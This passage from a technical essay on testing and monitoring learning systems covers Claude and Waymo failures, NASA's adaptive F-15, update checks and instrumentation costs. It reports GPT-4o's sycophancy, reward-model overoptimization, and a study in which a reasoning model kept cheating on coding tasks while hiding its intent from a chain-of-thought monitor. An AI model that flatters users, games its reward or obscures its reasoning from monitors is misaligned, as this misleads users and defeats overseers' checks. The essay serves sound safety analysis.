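Replay requires the system as it was at the time of the failure. The drone's memory of gusts may have changed over twenty later flights, so the maker needs a copy from just before the crash.

In March 2026, Liu and Chen's developers changed how the trading software looked up its stored models. Liu and Chen show that if an archive contains a recommendation but no record of the run that produced it, both lookup methods may fit the evidence equally well. A record of the run would show which method produced the recommendation, but it would not prove that the other method would have avoided a loss, because the later trades and prices could have been different too. Liu and Chen propose storing a link from every recommendation to its run, but they have not yet tested whether this improves diagnosis.

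Failures are also harder to trace when a program makes random choices. Engineers can sometimes store the seed, the starting number from which the program generates those choices. Without it, they have to repeat the run many times. The arithmetic is the same as for clean flights. If a fault appears in one run in 100, an engineer needs 299 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and another 299 without the fault to test a repair.

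A faithful replay can also stop being valid partway through. If the engineer tests a corrected planner and it turns left two seconds before the crash, the recorded images no longer show what the camera would have seen. From that point, the engineer needs a simulator, which may have faults of its own.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic, the US company that makes the language model Claude, faced several of these difficulties in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a month of complaints about poor answers to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

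From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

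On 25 August a wrong setting began to corrupt some outputs, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Around the same time, new code for choosing Claude's next word triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault was also small enough to be hard to detect. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and Claude usually gets 80 per cent right. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go to the wrong server and Claude fails all four, the score drops by less than one point, while chance alone typically moves it by nearly two. The routing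 error would not have affected a benchmark run on separate test servers.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the complaints began. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports looked like random variation. The company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately link them to the traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

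The compiler fault shows how a correct repair can expose another problem. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its code occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. Its engineers later traced the error to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so could rank different words highest. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault that sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words return completely wrong results.

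The fault appeared only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. It changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault. The same program gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which narrowed the search to one type of chip and its compiler.

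Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible, since reversing it had little downside. Without a reproduction, the diagnosis for that model is an inference from similar symptoms.

The company added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and continuous quality evaluations on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy. The production checks address the routing error most directly, because their questions take the same path as users' requests.

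A second round of complaints followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes them to three changes affecting Claude Code (its programming tool) and two related products. Anthropic quickly ruled out the systems that run the model as the cause, so continuous checks on those systems alone would have found nothing wrong.

According to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March to speed up responses. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses, then withdrew it four days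 later.

The changes of 4 March and 16 April apparently did what their developers intended and still made the product worse. Both would have passed a test that compared the software with its specification. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users again saw conflicting symptoms. In both years, the investigation followed users' complaints and the account of the causes came from the company itself.

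### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up one case on 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first known example of the fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta that also happened on 22 September. The report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

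FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. The district's bus drivers had not reported any violations. The cameras had recorded some, but nobody had searched the video for Waymo's cars until then. By late November the district had counted 19 violations.

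Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could now wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to make room.

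In terms of Tate's tree, the car detected and recognised the bus, but its software then decided to pass it for a bad reason. Training it to recognise buses better would not have fixed this. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The correction was meant to stop the cars from prioritising making room for another vehicle over staying stopped for a bus. The same release contained other improvements around school buses, so no one could tell from a later fall in violations which change had helped.

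On 24 November, Topka wrote to Waymo on behalf of the regulator (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether the company had a fix, would file a recall, and would stop operating while children travelled to and from school. On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall made no further changes to them because they all already had the new software.

Violations continued, and the school district, Austin ISD, complained that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. Only a record of the software version in each car can show whether they did.

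CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations between the update and late January. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is plausible. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, and the period included perhaps seven school weeks, allowing for holidays, so the old rate would have produced about ten violations.

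One of the later violations seems to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

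This incident looks like the autumn violations on the bus's video, but the messages between the car and the worker show that the worker gave the car a wrong answer. The November correction to the car's priorities could not have prevented that. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, which may include the source of the uncertainty that led the car to query the worker.

The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any that took place before the release had another cause. In December Waymo collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to the signals (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Travis Pickford, a police official for the Austin district, told the newspaper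 that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The weekly rate could still have fallen, because the period since the fix is much longer than the period before it. But the later incidents make it hard to argue that Waymo had found and removed every cause.

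The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure because the first known violation did not lead to one, and school buses run less often in summer. A better test would be to count how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after the update, and how many they passed illegally. For each violation, NHTSA would also need to know the car's software version, why the car moved and any messages sent to remote staff, to tell whether the cause was the old fault or a new one.

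## Watching a system that keeps learning

A record of software versions helps an investigator less when each machine learns separately. If a thousand drones each learn from their own flights, the fleet soon contains a thousand versions, and a test of one drone reveals less and less about the rest.

The owner of such a fleet has to watch more than its flights, because the learning process can become unstable, the behaviour it produces can get worse, and the standard for judging that behaviour can go out of date. Tate and colleagues expect a licence to limit how much a system may learn and where it may apply what it has learned. They want testers to monitor the learning module after release for signs that the system needs re-examination.

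### An oracle for convergence

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and it learns by adjusting them. Tate and colleagues reason that the weights should converge, or settle, over time. They propose an oracle that scores a system as undependable if its weights oscillate or cycle, even if all its decisions so far have been reasonable.

Suppose the power-line drone learns a single number, b, the distance in metres that a certain crosswind pushes it sideways, and steers to compensate. The true value is 3 and the drone starts at 0. After each flight it corrects b by a fraction k of the remaining error:

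new b = b + k(3 − b)

If k is 0.5, the estimate rises from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.6, then settles close to 3. If k is 2, it alternates between 0 and 6 forever, and every flight is three metres off its intended path. On a patrol planned at nine metres from the masts, the drone never comes closer than six, so it passes the five-metre rule every time. The convergence oracle would flag the cycle after a few flights. Without that warning, the owner might send the drone on a route seven metres from the masts, where the same error would break the rule.

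This oracle works only if b has a fixed correct value. If the owner fits a heavier camera every October and removes it every March, the correct value changes twice a year. The estimate of a drone that learns well will change with it, so steady weights would be a sign of a problem.

Measurement noise also keeps weights moving. If each flight's measurement of the drift has a standard deviation of one metre, an estimate with k at 0.5 will keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.58 metres. Reducing k to 0.1 cuts that to 0.23 metres. But after the camera change, a drone with k at 0.5 needs four flights to remove 90 per cent of its error, while one with k at 0.1 needs 22. A maker who tunes the drone to satisfy a convergence oracle may therefore make it slow to adapt.

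The weights of a large network are even harder to interpret, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. The weights can drift for months without any change in behaviour.

The weights are more useful when read together with the system's prediction error. If the weights are changing and the error is falling, the system is probably learning. If the weights keep changing while conditions are stable and the error stays high, the learning is probably unstable. If the weights are steady and the error is high, something may be preventing the system from learning, as happened with an experimental NASA aircraft.

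### What NASA's F-15 learned in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme put neural networks into the controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test whether they could keep a damaged aircraft flyable. NASA designed the first generation to map the aerodynamic changes caused by simulated failures. SpaceNews reported that one algorithm measured the aircraft's real stability and control characteristics in flight, and another tracked how far these differed from a network trained beforehand. That difference is worth logging on any learning machine because it shows how far the machine has moved from what its designers taught it.

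The second generation learned in flight in 2006 and did not need to identify the damage. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how it worked. The control software contained a reference model of how a well-behaved aircraft should respond to the stick. Three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, adjusted their weights up to 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's.

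To simulate damage, engineers froze the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling back on the stick then produced only half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

To restrict the learning, the engineers capped the size of each weight. They also gave the networks a dead zone, a range of small errors that the learning ignored, so that the weights would not change constantly. They set its width at 120 per cent of the errors they had seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

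A separate safety monitor, the "floating limiter", checked the networks' commands. It allowed a command to change by a large amount if it changed slowly, since a damaged aircraft may need a large permanent correction. If a command changed quickly in one direction, the monitor slowed it down, and if the rapid change persisted, the monitor disconnected the research system. It disconnected the system at once if a command went beyond the outer limits. The monitor caused no needless disconnections in normal flying, although aggressive flying triggered it a few times.

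NASA researchers also worked on measuring the networks' confidence. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes software that calculates an error bar around a network's output while it operates. A correction of two degrees is probably in the right direction if the error bar is a fifth of a degree, but may not be if it is three degrees. A narrow error bar does not show that the aircraft handles well, so NASA relied on its pilots to judge that.

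Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory. The table shows their ratings for holding a precise position.

| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
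| Normal position for level flight | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees below normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees below normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement in these flights (*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). In the best case, Pilot A felt the damaged aircraft handled almost like the undamaged one, and the networks cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. Pilot B gave two ratings of 7 because of a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's motion and kept it rocking.

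Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for the cause by putting the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. In one of the two bad flights, most of the odd behaviour came from a weight in the pitch network. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal but brought back some of the unwanted pitching. Raising a weight in the roll network from 0.15 to its cap of 0.5 also fixed the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

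The dead zone kept the roll network from making that change. Even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, so the roll weights barely moved. A convergence oracle would have passed the roll network even though the pilot rated the handling 7. One pitch weight was also steady, but only because it had reached its cap. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond to the oscillation, but it could also have made the network too sensitive to small errors.

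The pilots were learning too. When Pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen in its normal position and the networks off, he rated precise position-holding 5. On a later flight under the same conditions, he rated it 3, a better score. If NASA had compared his first flight with a later one that had the networks on, it would have credited the networks with his improvement. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not had time to get used to the failures. An owner who compares two versions of a drone has the same problem if the operators have learned to work around the old version's faults.

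### Checking an update

A damaged fighter jet has to adapt within seconds, but most of what the power-line drone learns can wait until it lands. Its maker can therefore turn continuous learning into a series of versions. Each drone saves its new weights and memory after the day's flights, and flies with them only after they pass a set of checks.

The maker first runs fixed regression tests, including tests on recordings of past crashes, on a copy with learning switched off so that the drone does not learn from them. Tate and colleagues would also test a learning system at several levels of experience. Their example is an engine that learns the best mixture of fuel and air for each temperature. They would test it when new and after it has gained experience, and test the algorithm that adjusts the mixture separately from the mixture currently in use.

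Next, the maker compares the old and new versions on the same inputs. Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 photographs and the new one on 960. The totals don't show that the new version corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 50 changed answers would occur about one time in five, so the improvement may be luck. The maker should examine the 20 new mistakes in any case, and reject the update if most of them are missed masts.

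The maker should also compare each new version with the one the authority licensed, because small changes add up. If each night's update changes the answers to 0.5 per cent of the photographs, it will pass any test that allows a 1 per cent change from the previous version. After 60 nights, the drone could disagree with the licensed version on up to 30 per cent of them. Limiting disagreement with the licensed version would be one way to enforce Tate and colleagues' cap on learning.

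A version that passes then goes to a small part of the fleet. Suppose the old version breaks the clearance rule on 1 per cent of flights, and 50 drones fly the new version ten times a day for four days. At the old rate, those 2,000 flights would produce about 20 violations. If the maker decides beforehand to withdraw the update at 30 or more, it has about a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing an update that changed nothing and a 96 per cent chance of catching one that doubled the violation rate. An update that raised the rate by a tenth would probably go undetected.

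Rolling back a learning system means restoring its earlier memory as well as its earlier software. If the faulty version recorded gusts in the wrong places, the old software will make poor decisions using those records. The maker needs a saved copy of the memory from before the update, and the drone will lose whatever it correctly learned since that copy was saved. If conditions have also changed, restoring the old version may not be enough, and the authority may then need the recall that Tate and colleagues propose.

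The checks take time, which can be a problem when somebody is trying to exploit the system. A month of checks, for example, is little use against an opponent who can find a new weakness in a week. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure how quickly an opponent can find new weaknesses and how quickly the developers can counter them.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had passed most of these kinds of checks, but it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later.

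In May 2025, OpenAI published an account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version had generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in a limited release that compared it with the old one. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

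The limited release had enough users to detect a change in what it measured. But it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. Running it for longer would have made the measurements more precise but would not have corrected for that preference.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the numerical results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers.

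OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating to train the model, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. The model was therefore trained partly to win user approval, which was also part of the evidence that the training had worked.

### Training on the oracle's scores

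An oracle makes mistakes, and a system trained on its scores learns to exploit them. Even just picking the update with the highest score takes advantage of these mistakes. Suppose the drone's maker has 20 candidate updates that are all equally good, and an oracle scores each with a random error of two points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the maker picks that update and reports its score as evidence, it reports an improvement that does not exist. A second oracle with independent errors would, on average, show no improvement.

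Training applies much stronger pressure than choosing among 20 candidates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of this pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other models to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model's answers to raise the imitations' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell.

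When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the improvement according to the stand-in followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true improvement peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. A developer who sees only the imitation's score cannot tell when the peak has passed. The experiment used a model in place of human judges, so the curve for real human preferences may differ.

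A monitor can lose its value in a similar way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote about doing so in its reasoning. Another model could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. After enough training that penalised the first model for reasoning the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. This supports Xiao and colleagues' advice not to train on the text that a grader reads.

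Oracle scores can still be a good training signal, but the maker should expect them to lose value as evidence once it trains on them, as happens when it builds an oracle into the drone's controls. It should keep some other oracles out of training entirely. NASA had such a check in its pilots' ratings. Its networks learned from the difference between the aircraft and the reference model, not from the ratings, and the ratings revealed a problem that the networks had not corrected. Keeping the scores out of the training program is not quite enough, because developers who reject every version that fails a particular test are also selecting for versions that pass it. The maker also needs to replace some of its tests from time to time.

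### When the standard changes too

Some standards should change. Tate and colleagues sketch requirements for a driverless lorry, which must stop at stop signs everywhere but adapt to drivers who behave differently in Rome and in Columbus. A limit on how long the lorry should wait before moving off might suit one city and not the other. Tate and colleagues would therefore have the licence state which requirements are permanent and which are temporary.

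Fredericks and Cheng, in *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, go further and let software adjust the tests while the system runs. Their framework, Proteus, tests a simulated network of computers that keep copies of each other's data and rearrange their connections when links fail. It gives each test a relevance score:

relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected + allowance|

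Suppose a test expects a disk to hold 100 gigabytes, with an allowance of 20. Damage reduces the capacity to 60, so the relevance is 1 − 40/120, or 0.67. This is below the pass mark of 0.75 that Fredericks and Cheng set, so the test fails. Proteus then checks a separate score for the goal that the test supports, such as keeping enough copies of the data. If that score is zero, the network has a real problem and needs to rearrange itself. If the score is above zero, Proteus treats the test as out of date and searches for an expected value that fits the damaged disk.

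Proteus never adjusts tests of safety or of other requirements that must always hold. These made up seven of the 36 tests in the experiment. If the result of one of these tests conflicts with its goal score, the software notifies an engineer.

Across 50 simulated runs, Proteus ran significantly fewer irrelevant tests than a fixed test plan did, and its tests disagreed with the goal scores less often. Some of that agreement is built in, because Proteus uses the goal scores to decide which tests to change. Fredericks and Cheng assumed that the goal scores were correct, and they measured how relevant the tests were, not how many faults the tests found. Running the tests increased the simulation's average running time from 13.8 to 23.0 seconds.

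The danger is that software will adjust the standard to fit a fault. Suppose the power-line drone has a check with an expected hover of five seconds before each mast and an allowance of five. A fault in the planner lengthens the hover to nine seconds. The relevance falls to 0.6 and the check fails, but the drone still gets home with enough battery, so a program with the same rule as Proteus would raise the expected hover to nine seconds. If the fault gets worse and the hover reaches 14 seconds, the program could raise it again. The check would keep passing until the drone ran short of battery, although it was meant to give a warning long before that.

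The maker can reduce this risk by running the original check alongside the adjusted one and recording both results. The software could tighten a standard on its own but need a person's approval to loosen it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend giving version numbers to the specifications that connect a system's learned parts to the rest, and updating them along with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. They would let AI models propose specifications but require independent checks before anyone relies on those specifications. With version numbers, an investigator could at least see that the hover limit had risen twice without any change in the drone's work.

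### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a working example of deciding in advance what may change and what must stay fixed. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying for permission for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

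A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining software that flags likely strokes on brain scans to read images from two more types of scanner. The second is a protocol that specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

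If the retrained software misses the pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also cannot use the plan to change the software's purpose, for example by having it look for tumours as well. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically, so the approach could in principle cover a device that learns in use, if the manufacturer can describe and test the changes in advance.

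A drone licence could work similarly. The authority might let the maker update the gust memory every night if the new version passes fixed tests and stays within a limit on total change from the licensed version. The maker would still have to apply before letting the drone fly closer to masts.

The protocol can test only for problems somebody anticipated. If GPT-4o had been subject to such a plan and the protocol had omitted sycophancy, the April update could have met every condition. An authority that approves changes in advance therefore still has reason to require monitoring after each release, a tested way to roll back, and a review of the protocol whenever it misses a failure.

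## What retained instruments cost the machine

Monitoring after each release uses the same processor, battery and radio link as the machine's real work. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that observing a running system usually slows it somewhat, and that developers should take particular care to limit this when monitors are deployed with the system. The effect on the machine depends mainly on what the instrument reads, how often, and whether the machine has to wait for the result.

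### Processor time and delay

The checks that need the least computing use numbers the machine already has. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a NASA monitor for an unpiloted aircraft steering itself along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. Once a second, the monitor reads these estimates and other signals, such as speed, and applies rules to them. One rule fires if the aircraft is on the right side of the runway and keeps pointing further right for more than ten seconds. Another allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., because in simulated runs the aircraft's own shadow disrupted the network's estimates later in the afternoon. He and Schumann call the extra computing minimal compared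 with that of the network. They give no figure, but the claim is plausible because the monitor makes only a few dozen comparisons a second.

Reading an instrument more often takes more processor time. *ROSGuard* (2025) measured how much a program slows down when it reads the processor's built-in performance counters while running on ROS 2, a widely used set of software for connecting the parts of a robot. The slowdown was low when readings were at least 500 microseconds apart, or at most 2,000 a second. If one reading takes five microseconds, 2,000 readings a second use 1 per cent of a processor core's time, and 20,000 use 10 per cent.

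A monitor can cause much longer delays if the machine has to wait for its verdict. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, built a monitor for long robot tasks, such as driving to a place or moving an arm. It intercepts each message about a task and holds it until a separate oracle returns a verdict. In a simulation, the monitor stopped a robot from driving unless its arm was in a safe position, without requiring changes to the driving or arm software.

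Each request, response and progress report needs its own verdict. If a task involves 60 such messages and each verdict takes two milliseconds, the monitor adds 120 milliseconds of waiting. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, for tasks of the same size. Longer results and additional pairs of communicating programs added more time, so no single overhead figure applied to every task. They ran the tasks one after another. If several tasks ran at once, messages would have to queue for the single connection to the oracle, and the delays could be longer.

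At eight metres a second, the power-line drone flies 16 millimetres while it waits two milliseconds for the oracle's verdict. If the oracle hangs for half a second, the drone flies four metres. In the earlier example, the drone needed 16 metres to stop and the better vision model reported the mast at 24 metres, so this delay would use up half of the eight metres to spare. The maker therefore has to decide what the drone does when a verdict is late, such as slowing down after 20 milliseconds without one. An oracle that scores flights afterwards causes no such delay.

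Developers can also reserve processor cores for urgent work so that instruments do not compete with it. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes racing software designed for speeds of 75 metres a second, calls this an established method. At that speed, a vehicle travels 75 centimetres during a ten-millisecond delay. Reserving cores is harder on a small drone, whose computer may have only four.

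Checks on a deployed language model use computing power that could otherwise serve users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, mainly about weapons. The screening increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), applies a check that needs little computing to all traffic and a more demanding one only to suspicious exchanges. Together with other changes, this cut the computing required by a factor of 40 compared with a demanding classifier that read every exchange in full. If the first check adds 0.5 per cent to the model's computing, the second adds 50 per cent, and 2 per cent of exchanges go on to the second, the total added is 0.5 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.5 per cent. The drawback is that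 a harmful exchange that passes the first check never reaches the second.

### Power and weight

On a flying machine, an instrument's weight can matter more than the electricity it uses. Suppose the drone weighs four kilograms, uses 400 watts to hover and can stay up for 30 minutes. The maker adds a separate monitoring computer that weighs 150 grams and draws ten watts. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so the extra weight costs

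400 × [(4.15 / 4)^1.5 − 1] ≈ 23 watts

The drone now needs about 433 watts, and its flight time falls to just under 28 minutes. More than two-thirds of that loss comes from the computer's weight. Running the monitor on the existing flight computer would avoid the extra weight but take processor time from the vision model and planner. The weight and the ten watts would have little effect on a driverless lorry.

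### How much to record

Suppose the drone's cameras, laser rangefinder and internal logs produce 200 megabytes a second, or 360 gigabytes in a 30-minute flight. A thousand drones each flying ten times a day would produce 3.6 million gigabytes a day. Each drone can store one flight's data on board, but sending that data over a 20-megabit-per-second mobile connection would take 40 hours.

The maker can keep less, but each reduction makes some failures harder to explain.

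| What the maker keeps | Data per flight | Time to send | What it can no longer diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at 200 MB a second | 360 GB | 40 hours | Only causes that no sensor or log captured |
| Three 20-second windows around alarms | 12 GB | 80 minutes | Failures that raised no alarm, and causes from before the window |
| Detected objects, obstacle maps and plans, at 100 kB a second | 180 MB | 72 seconds | Whether the camera missed a mast or the vision model failed to recognise it |
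| Scores alone, at 1 kB a second | 1.8 MB | Under a second | Which part of the drone was at fault |

Alarms can't be predicted, so to save the 15 seconds of images before each alarm and the five seconds after it, the drone has to keep the latest 15 seconds in memory throughout the flight, which takes three gigabytes. If an alarm comes 20 seconds after the mistake that caused it, the drone has already overwritten the images from the moment of the mistake.

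These windows, like reviews of flagged flights, cannot show what the monitors missed. The maker could also save one 20-second window at a random point in each flight, which would take another four gigabytes. Over 3,000 flights, the maker would have nearly 17 hours of ordinary flying to check.

The smaller log of objects, maps and plans covers the whole flight, so it could show that the drone loaded an outdated mast map at take-off. For many failures, this log and the recordings saved around each alarm would together be nearly as useful as the full recording, and they would take up about 12 gigabytes instead of 360. But if the drone hit a mast without raising an alarm, the maker would have no images to show whether the camera captured the mast.

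Scores alone can still show that the clearance margin is shrinking, but the maker would have to fly the drone again with fuller recording to find the fault. If the maker later discovers an error in the oracle, it can correct old scores only if the drone saved the measurements behind them.

Compressing the images would save space in the two larger recordings. However, the vision model might respond differently to compressed images, in which case a replay would no longer match the flight.

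Porter and colleagues, whose built-in recorder would supply this data, expect testers to record nearly everything at first, because nobody yet knows which signals matter. After release, a smaller core set of signals may be enough. They want developers to be able to resume recording the others after an update or an accident, so the recorder needs spare capacity from the start.

### When measuring changes the behaviour

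An instrument can change the behaviour it measures, which engineers call the probe effect. Jason Gait studied this in *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986) by adding delays to faulty programs whose parts ran at the same time. The delays could hide the timing faults, so a program might work with an instrument attached and fail without it. The compiler fault that Anthropic traced in 2025 could also change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

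Suppose one of the drone's programs updates the wind estimate while another uses it to plan the route. Logging slows the planner by three milliseconds, so it reads the new estimate in every test. Without logging, the planner sometimes reads the old estimate and plans for wind that has already changed. If the maker tests the drone with logging and removes the logging before release, customers receive a version that nobody has tested.

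Keeping the logging in place avoids this problem, as long as it does the same work in service as it did in the tests. A maker that reduces the recording from 200 megabytes a second to one kilobyte also changes the timing, so it should repeat its regression tests on the exact version it plans to release, with the reduced recording.

In a robot, an instrument can also interfere by adding network traffic. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ROS 2 program normally sends a separate copy of its data to every subscriber. A recording tool has to subscribe too. If the program sends f messages a second, each of s bytes, the recorder adds at least s × f bytes a second to the traffic.

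A drone might send half-megabyte images to a pilot's screen ten times a second, using 40 of the 70 megabits a second that its radio link can carry. If a recorder on the ground subscribes to the same images, the drone has to send 80 megabits a second, so some of the pilot's images may be lost.

Yu and colleagues tested this effect by running seven robot workloads on a laptop, a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson, a small computer often used in robots. On a saturated link, tools that subscribed to the data caused the intended recipient to lose 38.5 per cent of its messages. They also increased by up to 2.6 times the traffic that programs use to find one another.

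The recorder and the intended recipient lost different messages. After a crash, the recording may contain a mast warning that never reached the planner. An engineer who relied on the recording would wrongly conclude that the planner had received the warning and not acted on it.

The tool that Yu and colleagues propose passively copies packets as they pass through a computer's network interface. It never subscribes, so the sender transmits nothing extra and the network load is lower. In their tests, it caused no message loss on the saturated link and used up to seven times less processor time and 28 times less memory than the other tools. These are best-case figures from the tool's own developers.

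The passive observation tool works only with unencrypted traffic from one family of network protocols. It cannot record data that a program never sends, such as the vision model's internal values. Because it only copies messages, it also cannot stop a dangerous command.

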